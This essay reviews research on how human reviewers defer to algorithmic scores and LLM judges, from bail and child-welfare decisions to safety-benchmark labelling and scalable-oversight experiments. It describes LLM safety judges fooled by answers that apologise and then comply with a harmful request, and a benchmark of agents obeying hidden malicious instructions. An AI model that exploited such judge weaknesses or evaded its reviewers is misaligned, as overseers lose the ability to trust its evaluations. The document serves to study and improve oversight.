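Researchers could not ethically show wrong scores to people deciding real cases, but an accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, came close to that experiment. Call workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect. In August 2016, the county began giving them a score from 1 to 20 that predicted later harm, such as a child's removal from home. If the predicted risk of removal was high enough, the screen also showed a "mandatory" flag, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close the case.

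The software had a fault. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the score on the screen could differ from the one that the model should have produced. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the correct scores and examined decisions on 11,802 reports from before and after the introduction of the tool:

| Reports | Share sent for investigation |
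|---|---|
| Correct score would earn a flag, before the tool | 58% |
| Correct score would earn a flag, after the tool | 71% |
| Flag shown, rightly or wrongly | 66% |
| Flag shown by mistake | 57% |

Workers overrode 43% of the mistaken flags and sent the other 57% for investigation, but they may not have deferred to the tool in all those cases. Before the tool, they investigated about 45% of all reports, and 58% of those whose correct score would have triggered a flag. If they would have investigated the wrongly flagged reports at a rate between these two without the flag, the flag raised that rate by at most about 12 percentage points.

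Workers were better at catching scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the others. This shows that they used information other than the displayed score. They could still see a family's history in the county's records, which the fault did not affect. They had also learned the job before the score existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether later recruits would do as well.

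Measuring deference, however, requires comparing reports that have the same correct score but different displayed scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues made this comparison for reports that should have been flagged. Workers investigated about the same share of them whatever score they saw, even when the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low. Falsely reassuring scores therefore appeared to have no effect.

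The share of such reports that were investigated rose from 58% to 71% when the tool was introduced. If the displayed score made no difference, something else must have caused the rise. Workers may have begun to read the records more carefully, or the reports with faulty scores may have been more alarming in ways that the model did not capture. The evidence is also limited, because most displayed scores were right or nearly right and few had large errors.

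Reviewers corrected scores much less when they were too high, except at the top of the scale. The Greek teachers show a similar pattern, since the AI label reduced corrections only for grades that were mistakenly harsh. But De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study that found the reverse among Maryland judges who received wrongly calculated sentencing recommendations. The judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient towards violent offenders and to discount those that were mistakenly severe. Respect for strictness therefore doesn't by itself explain why reviewers tolerate one kind of error more than the other.

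### Judges with and without a risk score

Judges in many American courts receive scores predicting whether a defendant will offend again. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied the introduction of these scores in sentencing. In response, judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores, but there was no detectable gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment. In an earlier version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) reported that judges seemed to use the scores less over time, whereas we would expect deference to grow if it came mainly from habit.

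Two randomised trials give more direct measurements. Both used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which predicts from a person's age and criminal record whether they will miss a court date or commit a new crime if released before trial. A local formula turns its scores into a recommendation. In Dane County, Wisconsin, case numbers issued in order of arrival determined whether the judge received a PSA. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the judge always had the arresting officer's sworn account too, and sometimes heard from the defence about the person's job and family. In four Utah counties, judges decided from documents, without a hearing.

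Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 decisions from Dane County, and Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, analysed 9,855 from Utah. Because the researchers could calculate the recommendation even when the judge did not see it, their tables reveal how often judges would have agreed with it anyway:

| | PSA hidden | PSA shown |
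|---|---|---|
| Dane County: decisions that matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| – released without bail, when the PSA favoured this | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| – required cash bail, when the PSA favoured this | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Utah: decisions that matched the recommendation | 42.3% | 48.3% |
| – released without bail, when the PSA favoured this | 20.2% | 28.1% |
| – required cash bail, when the PSA did not favour release | 85.3% | 84.4% |

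In both Wisconsin and Utah, seeing the PSA raised judges' agreement with it by about 6 percentage points. Legally trained people with public responsibility for real defendants were clearly influenced by the PSA, but were far from rubber-stamping it. Whether it made them stricter or more lenient depended on how strict they already were compared with it. In Wisconsin, the PSA's recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions, and its largest effect was to increase bail. In Utah, judges were much harsher than the PSA, and seeing it led them to release more people. It did not make them stricter, but they already required bail in 85% of the cases where the PSA did not favour release, so there was little room for an increase.

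### Measuring whether the score improved decisions

Whether judges were right to move is harder to find out. If a judge requires bail, nobody learns what the defendant would have done after an unconditional release. Ben-Michael and colleagues count a decision as wrong if the judge releases someone who then offends, or requires bail from someone who would not have offended if released. They cannot observe the second kind of error, but it equals the share of all defendants who would not offend if released, minus those whom the judge released and who did not offend. Random assignment makes the first of these quantities the same, on average, with and without the PSA, so it cancels out:

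change in error rate = change in (released and offended) − change in (released and did not offend)

In an invented example, judges who don't see the score release 750 of 1,000 people, of whom 100 offend. Judges who see it release 740 of another 1,000, of whom 98 offend. With the score, judges release 2 fewer people who offend and 8 fewer who don't, so the score causes −2 − (−8) = 6 additional errors per 1,000 cases. The method assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision, so defendants must not know whether the judge saw it.

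In Dane County, the PSA did not significantly change the judge's error rate. Following it in every case would have done worse than the judge for missed court dates and new violent crimes, mainly because it would have required bail from more people who would have caused no problem. A large language model in the judge's place also did worse. These comparisons count requiring bail unnecessarily and releasing someone who then causes a problem as equally bad, so someone who thinks a violent crime is much worse than an unnecessary night in jail could reach a different conclusion.

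### Crowd workers with the same kind of score

Crowd workers given similar scores have not deferred dramatically either. In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (2019), Nina Grgić-Hlača, Christoph Engel and Krishna Gummadi asked lay people to predict whether real defendants would offend again, with or without advice from a commercial risk tool. The advice had a small effect, mostly shifting predictions towards not reoffending. Participants followed the advice more when they were paid to follow it, but not when they were paid for accuracy or told after each case who had been right.

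In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen ran a similar experiment on Mechanical Turk. Participants who saw a risk score still predicted less accurately than the score alone, and could not reliably judge their own accuracy or the score's. The score also raised their risk predictions more for Black defendants and lowered them more for white defendants.

Crowd workers and judges both moved modestly towards the score, so it is hard to argue that low stakes inflate deference in this kind of task. The shift may have been modest because forecasting crime differs from labelling an easy picture. Nobody can see the right answer, most people have firm views about crime, and a forecast that turns out wrong may still have been reasonable. The comparison between the two groups is loose, however, because crowd workers had to predict what someone would do, whereas judges had to decide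 what to do about it and were legally required to consider other factors.

The racial differences did not appear everywhere. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that the Allegheny tool widened the gap between Black and white children, but they cite a Kentucky study in which judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Override records can help find such patterns but are not enough to explain them.

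### What an override rate leaves out

Most organisations have no trial, only a log of how often reviewers overrode the machine. With the PSA shown, the judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, went against it in 24.5% of cases, and judges in Utah did so in 51.7%. Showing the score changed the agreement rate by about the same amount in both places, but the Utah judges would have agreed with it less often without seeing it. An auditor who had only the override rates might wrongly conclude that Wisconsin relied on the score and Utah largely ignored it.

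A rise or fall in overrides is equally ambiguous. Reviewers who begin to override more often may have lost patience with the machine, or they may have noticed that it has got worse. Even a comparison with the unaided rate shows only the net effect, so in the two trials with 6-point rises, the score may also have pushed some decisions the other way.

Reviewers may override a risk score even when they agree with it. Imai and colleagues point out that a risk score predicts what will happen if nobody intervenes, which does not show whether bail would help. Some people will offend with or without bail, and for others it may make offending more likely. A judge can therefore accept that a defendant is high-risk and still have a good reason for release. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges departed from recommendations systematically, which suggested that the judges had other aims. A hotline worker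 may likewise close a high-scoring case because an investigator visited the family last week.

Later arrests give only limited evidence of whether judges decided well. In Utah, when the PSA favoured release and the judge did not see it, 9.8% of the people judges released were arrested again within two years, compared with 14.0% of those who had to post bail. The judges may have noticed something in the police account that the score did not reflect. But bail and time in jail can themselves change what people do, so Imai and colleagues caution against treating such raw differences as evidence of good or bad decisions.

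An organisation can measure how much its reviewers defer as the courts did, by calculating the machine's verdict for every case but hiding it from reviewers in a random share of them. This is slow if the effect is small. Dane County's 1,891 cases gave an estimate of 5.6 percentage points with a standard error of 2.0, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 10 points. A company whose evaluators label thousands of chatbot answers a week could get a more precise estimate in a few days.

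## Reviewers who judge the outputs of AI systems

Evaluators who follow an LLM judge's labels can change how accurate it appears to be, because AI developers test LLM judges against labels from people. If the evaluators copied the LLM judge's mistakes, the test counts those mistakes as correct answers. By comparison, a courtroom judge who follows a risk score changes the outcome for one defendant.

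### Model suggestions in a labelling task

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured this effect with 410 Prolific workers, who made more than 7,000 annotations. In the main experiment, workers read 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about health and COVID-19 vaccination and marked which of 20 themes each contained, such as mistrust of vaccines or a wish to get back to normal. Five workers labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted as present if at least three chose it.

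A control group worked unaided. Three other groups saw themes that GPT-4 had suggested, as a plain list, as a list credited to AI, or already highlighted on the form. A further group saw a plain list from Llama 3.1, an open model.

Unaided workers averaged 54 seconds per excerpt. The groups that saw suggestions averaged between 66 and 91 seconds, perhaps because they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. Assisted workers felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but did no better on questions that tested basic understanding.

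Workers' labels moved much closer to GPT-4's when they saw its suggestions. The overlap between the majority's labels and GPT-4's was 40% without the suggestions and 81% to 87% with them. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent this shift.

Schroeder and colleagues then graded each model against both sets of human labels. They used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's labels that people also gave) with recall (the share of people's labels that the model also gave):

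F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Labels treated as correct | GPT-4's average F1 | Llama's average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| From unaided workers | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| From workers who saw that model's suggestions | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The models' labels were the same in both rows. GPT-4's score for the health education and support theme rose from 0.20 to 0.76.

Some of GPT-4's suggestions may have improved the workers' labels. People overlook things when they have 20 themes to consider, and the unaided workers often disagreed with each other. They found only 4 excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, while workers who saw GPT-4's plain list found 19. Perhaps many of the additional excerpts did contain the theme. But GPT-4's score would have risen whether its suggestions corrected the workers or misled them, so we can't tell from the higher score which happened. Experts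 who had seen neither set of labels could find out by reading the disputed excerpts.

Measuring agreement between annotators, which researchers often treat as a sign that labels are reliable, would not have caught the problem. In this experiment, full agreement among all five workers rose from 8% without suggestions to 38% with highlighted ones, but people who copy the same suggestions will agree even if the suggestions are bad.

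Like crowd workers generally, the workers had reason to give the answers a client seemed to want. Schroeder and colleagues accept that specialists might be harder to sway. Whether an excerpt expresses a theme such as "mistrust" is more open to interpretation than whether a recipe produces poisonous gas, but many safety labels, such as "manipulative", are about as open to interpretation as the themes.

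### How copying raises Cohen's kappa

Developers often report how well an LLM judge matches people using Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the rate of agreement two raters would reach if each kept their overall share of "safe" and "unsafe" labels but assigned them at random. A kappa of 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree.

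Suppose an LLM judge and a group of reviewers each call half of a set of answers unsafe, so that chance agreement is 50%. Working unaided, the reviewers agree with the judge on 75% of the answers, which gives a kappa of (0.75 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.50. Then suppose they see the judge's verdict first and copy it in half of their reviews, chosen at random. They agree with it on all of those and on 75% of the rest, or 87.5% overall, so kappa rises to 0.75 even though the judge has not improved.

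| Share of reviews that copy the verdict | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 0.50 |
| A quarter | 81.25% | 0.625 |
| Half | 87.5% | 0.75 |
| Three quarters | 93.75% | 0.875 |
| All | 100% | 1.00 |

If c is the share of reviews that copy the machine's verdict, the observed kappa is c + (1 − c) × the unaided kappa. An organisation can estimate c by hiding the verdict on a random share of answers, as in the court trials. If kappa is 0.75 with the verdict on screen and 0.50 without it, c is (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 50%. If reviewers copy only some kinds of verdict, the result no longer gives the share of copied reviews. It still gives the net share of disagreements that disappeared when reviewers saw the verdict, as long as chance agreement stays the same.

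*IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, reports an average kappa of 0.64 between GPT-4o and human annotators on a sample of 3,000 outputs. If the annotators had copied half of their labels from GPT-4o, and chance agreement were fixed, the kappa for the labels they chose themselves would be only 0.28. Readers therefore need to know what the annotators could see before judging whether 0.64 shows good agreement.

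### Blind labels and approved labels

Several 2026 safety benchmarks hide the judge's output from the people who check it. For *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), which measures how often models invent facts about their users, a human annotator labelled 400 claims without seeing the judge's label, its reasoning or the name of the model under test. The researchers also shuffled the claims so that their order provided no clues. For *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), the researchers used the judge's safety label only after annotation, to calculate agreement.

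Other projects ask a person to approve the machine's label. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark about public comments on US regulations, is a clear example, though it is not a safety project. One of the researchers saw each item with the model's label and decided whether the label was right. The researcher judged it right on 97 of 102 items, or 95%. The paper acknowledges that this was "a verification check, not a blind re-annotation".

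That 95% is numerically close to a result from *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents that operate computers plan safely. Two annotators judged 216 records of agents at work without seeing the LLM judge's verdict or explanation. They agreed with each other on 210 records, and the judge matched them on 202 of those, or 96%. The annotators and the judge therefore reached the same answers separately, at least on the clearer cases, whereas the 95% comes from one person who had seen the model's answers and objected to few of them.

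Blind checks can also show that an AI judge misses many cases. *INFUSE* (2026) tests whether AI agents obey malicious instructions hidden in material they read. Human annotators labelled cases without seeing any judge's output. GPT-4o-mini, judging alone, caught only 60% of the cases they labelled as compromised, while a committee of judges caught 95%. The researchers had deliberately included many cases on which the committee disagreed, so the single judge would probably do better on an ordinary sample.

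That judge would have looked better if reviewers had been asked to approve its verdicts. It misses 40 out of 100 compromised cases. If reviewers saw its verdicts and copied half of them, they would also miss about 20 of those 40 cases. Measured against their labels, the judge would appear to have caught at least 60 out of 80 compromised cases, or 75%, rather than its actual 60%.

Something like this may have happened in a benchmark of conversations with Replika, a companion chatbot (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, *AICompanionBench*, 2026). One annotator sorted 2,123 conversations into eight kinds of harm or "no harm". Twenty language models did the same, and their most common answer for each conversation agreed with the annotator's at a kappa of 0.59. The annotator then reviewed and finalised the labels, using the models' predictions as a reference. Ren and colleagues scored the same 20 models against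 the final labels, and the best, GPT-4o, was about 86% accurate.

The second pass may well have corrected mistakes, since one person labeling 2,000 conversations will make some. But unless the annotator revised a label for some other reason, the pass could only move labels closer to the models' majority view or leave them unchanged. Scores against both the original and the final labels would show how much this affected the results. A second person could also have settled the disagreements without knowing which label came from the models.

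Language models also chose which conversations the annotator saw. Ren and colleagues started with 43,851 and kept only those that several models had flagged as unsafe. If all the models missed some subtle form of manipulation, conversations containing it never reached a person, and the benchmark can't show what was missed.

In *SalamahBench* (2026), an Arabic safety benchmark, a person settles the cases on which two AI judges disagree. Other reviewers check the combined set for false alarms and accept or reject the assigned category of harm. Sending people the disagreements uses their time efficiently, but errors that both judges share get the least attention.

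*BabelSafe* (2026) treats the consensus of five language models as the correct answer and compares human annotators with it, reversing the usual roles. The annotators agreed with the models' labels 81.6% of the time on average. The other 18.4% could be human mistakes or errors shared by all five models, and an agreement rate can't distinguish between them.

Researchers can also reuse blind labels. In *Beyond Binary Labels*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared 14 set-ups of safety classifiers and LLM judges with the same 236 human labels. The annotators worked from the conversation and a written definition of the harm. Agreement ranged from 69% to 95%, and the set-up with the highest agreement gave the judge a checklist written for each prompt. If the annotators had seen one judge's verdicts first, the comparison would have favoured that judge and any others that made similar mistakes.

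### Why a confident verdict can be wrong

An LLM judge can agree with people for the wrong reason. Chatbots usually apologise when they refuse a dangerous request, so an apology is a good sign that an answer is safe. A judge that relies on this sign will do well until a chatbot apologises and then complies with the request.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 LLM judges on pairs of answers. Each pair contained an original answer and a copy that opened with an apology, and the judges were asked which was safer. In one example, a user asks for ten tweets claiming that chemtrails are real. The altered answer begins by saying sorry, as a chatbot it cannot respond, and then gives the tweets anyway. The right response is a tie, since the content is otherwise the same.

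Nine of the 11 judges preferred the apologetic version. The researchers measured this preference as the share of pairs the apologetic version won minus the share the original won, which reached 98% for GPT-4 Turbo. Command R clearly preferred the original, and Command R Plus rated nearly every pair a tie.

The effect was smaller when the judges compared answers from two different models, as developers do in practice. Adding apologies to one model's answers changed its win rate by up to 15 percentage points. Swapping the order of the two answers changed the result by up to 29 points. Panels of judges were more robust but still sensitive to such features.

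These judges date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures don't describe current ones, but the reasoning about validation still applies. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that judges that agreed more with people were not necessarily harder to fool. If 80% of the safe answers in a test set contain an apology, high agreement doesn't show whether a judge is recognising danger or apologies.

A stated confidence can hide the same weakness, even when it is accurate on average. Take the earlier example of 1,000 answers labelled "safe, 97% confident", of which 30 are unsafe. Suppose 900 of the answers are ordinary, and 9 of them are unsafe. The other 100 open with an apology, and 21 of those are unsafe. The judge is right 97% of the time overall, but only 79% of the time on the apologetic answers. An evaluator who knows only the overall figure has no reason to check those answers more carefully. An evaluator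 who is also skimming may read only the apology and make the same mistake as the judge.

### Rare unsafe answers

As an LLM judge improves, fewer of the answers it labels safe are actually unsafe, and people are bad at finding things they rarely see. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and normal. The students knew what share of the cells was cancerous. When it was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells.

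Asking more reviewers made the miss rate slightly worse. If three reviewers each miss 51.1% of unsafe items independently, the majority misses 51.6%, because a majority vote favours whichever answer is more common. Majority votes help only when the typical reviewer is more likely than not to catch the item.

In the example above, a reviewer who missed half of the 30 unsafe answers would catch only 15, even without deferring to the judge. Kokje's participants similarly leaned towards answering "match" when mismatched faces were rare.

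Raw agreement is also a nearly useless measure when unsafe answers are rare. If 5% of answers are unsafe, a judge that calls everything safe agrees with perfect reviewers 95% of the time, even though its kappa is 0.

Epping and colleagues tested some remedies on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images in contests. Of the cells that needed labels, 20% were cancerous. The researchers mixed in images with known answers and told participants after each one whether they had been right. When 20% of these feedback images also showed cancerous cells, people who answered yes or no missed 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells. When half did, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

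Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also helped. When 20% of the feedback images showed cancerous cells, combining nine yes-or-no answers per image still missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Combining nine probabilities, after a statistical correction based on the images with known answers, missed about 9% and gave false alarms on only about 3% of normal cells.

A company could similarly mix known unsafe answers into its evaluators' queue and tell them afterwards which ones they missed. However, these participants judged cell images rather than chatbot answers, and they saw no machine verdict. An evaluator has to deal with both the rarity of unsafe answers and the machine's "safe" label, and it is unclear how the two effects combine.

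### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Evaluators increasingly have to judge answers that they could not have produced themselves. Researchers who study scalable oversight look for methods that let people, or weaker but trusted models, supervise stronger AI systems. An influential 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues seemed encouraging, because people who could chat with a language model answered hard questions better than either people or the model did alone.

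In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the transcripts. They suspect that part of that success came from a simple strategy of answering when people knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the model. On MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, participants who ended up right had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up wrong. Participants did best when they sent none. If cross-examining the model had exposed its errors, we might expect longer conversations to end in correct answers more often.

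This evidence is indirect, because people probably ask more about questions they find hard, and they would get more of those wrong whatever strategy they used. The pattern also did not appear in a task about long stories that participants had no time to read. Recchia and colleagues point out that the strategy would not have helped there, since hardly anyone could know the answers beforehand.

The strategy can beat both the person and the model, yet it stops working as oversight when the model improves. In an invented example, someone knows the answers to 40 out of 100 yes-or-no questions and would have to guess the other 60, which gives 70 correct answers alone:

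| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Model right on the 40 questions the person knows | 30 | 40 |
| Model right on the other 60 | 45 | 54 |
| Model alone | 75 | 94 |
| Person who answers what they know and otherwise defers | 85 | 94 |
| Model errors the person catches | 10 of 25 | 0 of 6 |

With the weaker model, the person corrects 10 errors, and the pair scores 85, higher than either would alone. The stronger model makes errors only on things the person doesn't know, so the person corrects none of them, yet the pair's score rises to 94. Someone who looked only at the score would think oversight had improved.

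Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments of their own. In the first, 192 Prolific participants answered difficult two-option questions after chatting with GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people who chatted with it were right 69% of the time. A second group also read the model's arguments for both options and scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

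The main experiment gave people more time and better tools. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 questions over several weeks on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants estimated the probability of each option, read an answer from GPT-4 and revised their estimate. They then spent about 20 minutes on online research before giving a final estimate. They knew the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and it was right on 75% of the questions. Half of the participants also received six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up.

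The suggestions did not help. Participants who received them were right 73% of the time, and the others 74%. Both groups would have done about as well by accepting every answer without research. One reason may be that the suggestions were poor. On the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Participants also became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong, though they moved less towards its wrong answers than towards its right ones. Many treated a failure to find a contradiction as confirmation. One wrote that no information had "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

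A little of this confidence would be reasonable. Suppose a model answers 75 of 100 questions correctly, and research exposes 10 of its 25 errors. Of the 90 remaining answers, 75 are right, so confidence in each should rise from 75% to 83%, including the 15 that are wrong. But confidence in the 10 exposed errors should fall to zero, so average confidence across all 25 wrong answers should fall to 50%. In the experiment, average confidence in the wrong answers rose. Participants must have given too much weight to finding nothing, or found material that seemed to support the wrong answer. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias. The result rests on only 12 wrong answers, some of which may have been unusually hard to refute.

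Participants gave their own estimates before seeing GPT-4's answer, but deciding first again failed to keep them independent. Because no group did the research without seeing the answer, the experiment can't show how much better people would have done if they hadn't seen it.

More elaborate methods may work better, but Recchia and colleagues know of no public test in which a method with human judges did better than showing the judges the answer that a leading model had chosen for itself. They argue that new methods should have to beat this baseline. Earlier experiments found that judges did better when two AI systems debated in front of them than when a single AI adviser argued for one answer. But the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, so simply deferring to it was a poor strategy.

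### Warnings about AI error

A simpler intervention is to warn reviewers that the machine makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026) tested this in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. Participants diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of dark and light cells, where a majority of one particular colour indicated the disease. An AI labelled 60 samples and mislabelled 10 of them, all of which had the same 40/60 mix of colours. The participants then judged 25 more samples without the AI.

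In the first experiment, 175 students received different information about the AI. These are their error rates on samples with the mix that the AI always got wrong:

| Information before the task | With the AI | After the AI was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| None about accuracy | 29% | 19% |

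The two statements about accuracy are equivalent, but the one about errors seems to have made people more careful. Vicente and Matute's follow-up tests don't establish their conclusion that emphasising errors works better than emphasising accuracy, because the difference between those two groups could easily be due to chance. The only clear difference was in the second half of the AI-assisted samples, between people who read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong and people who read nothing about accuracy.

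A second experiment, with 198 people on Prolific, tested a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. Warned participants made errors on about 17% of the samples that the AI mislabelled, compared with about 30% for those who read only that AI can reduce human error. The warning did not noticeably increase mistakes on samples that the AI labelled correctly. This is only weak evidence against Laux and Ruschemeier's fear that warnings will make overseers discount good advice, because most of those samples were so easy that people hardly needed the advice.

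The warnings reduced the AI's influence without removing it. In a third experiment, warned participants who had the AI's help still made more errors than a group that worked without AI throughout. Neither the second nor the third experiment found a significant difference between an AI that missed the disease and one that raised false alarms. The Greek teachers, by contrast, deferred more to an AI than to a colleague only when the suggested grade was too harsh.

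In the second experiment, unwarned participants still misjudged about 28% of the samples with the critical mix after the AI was switched off, compared with about 14% for warned participants. The unwarned participants seem to have learned the AI's mistaken rule. An evaluator who has spent months confirming an LLM judge's labels may similarly have absorbed its standard for what counts as unsafe, and briefly hiding the labels in a blind review would not undo that. An organisation that wants an independent check should give the blind sample to people who have not worked with the judge.

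The participants in these experiments were students, freelancers and crowd workers, not professional AI safety evaluators, and both Schroeder and colleagues and Recchia and colleagues leave open whether experts would defer less. An expert recognises more errors, which should help in the same way as knowing the answers to 80 of the 100 questions instead of 40. But a company that employs experts is also likely to give them the hardest outputs of its most capable models, and even experts may have to look things up to judge those.
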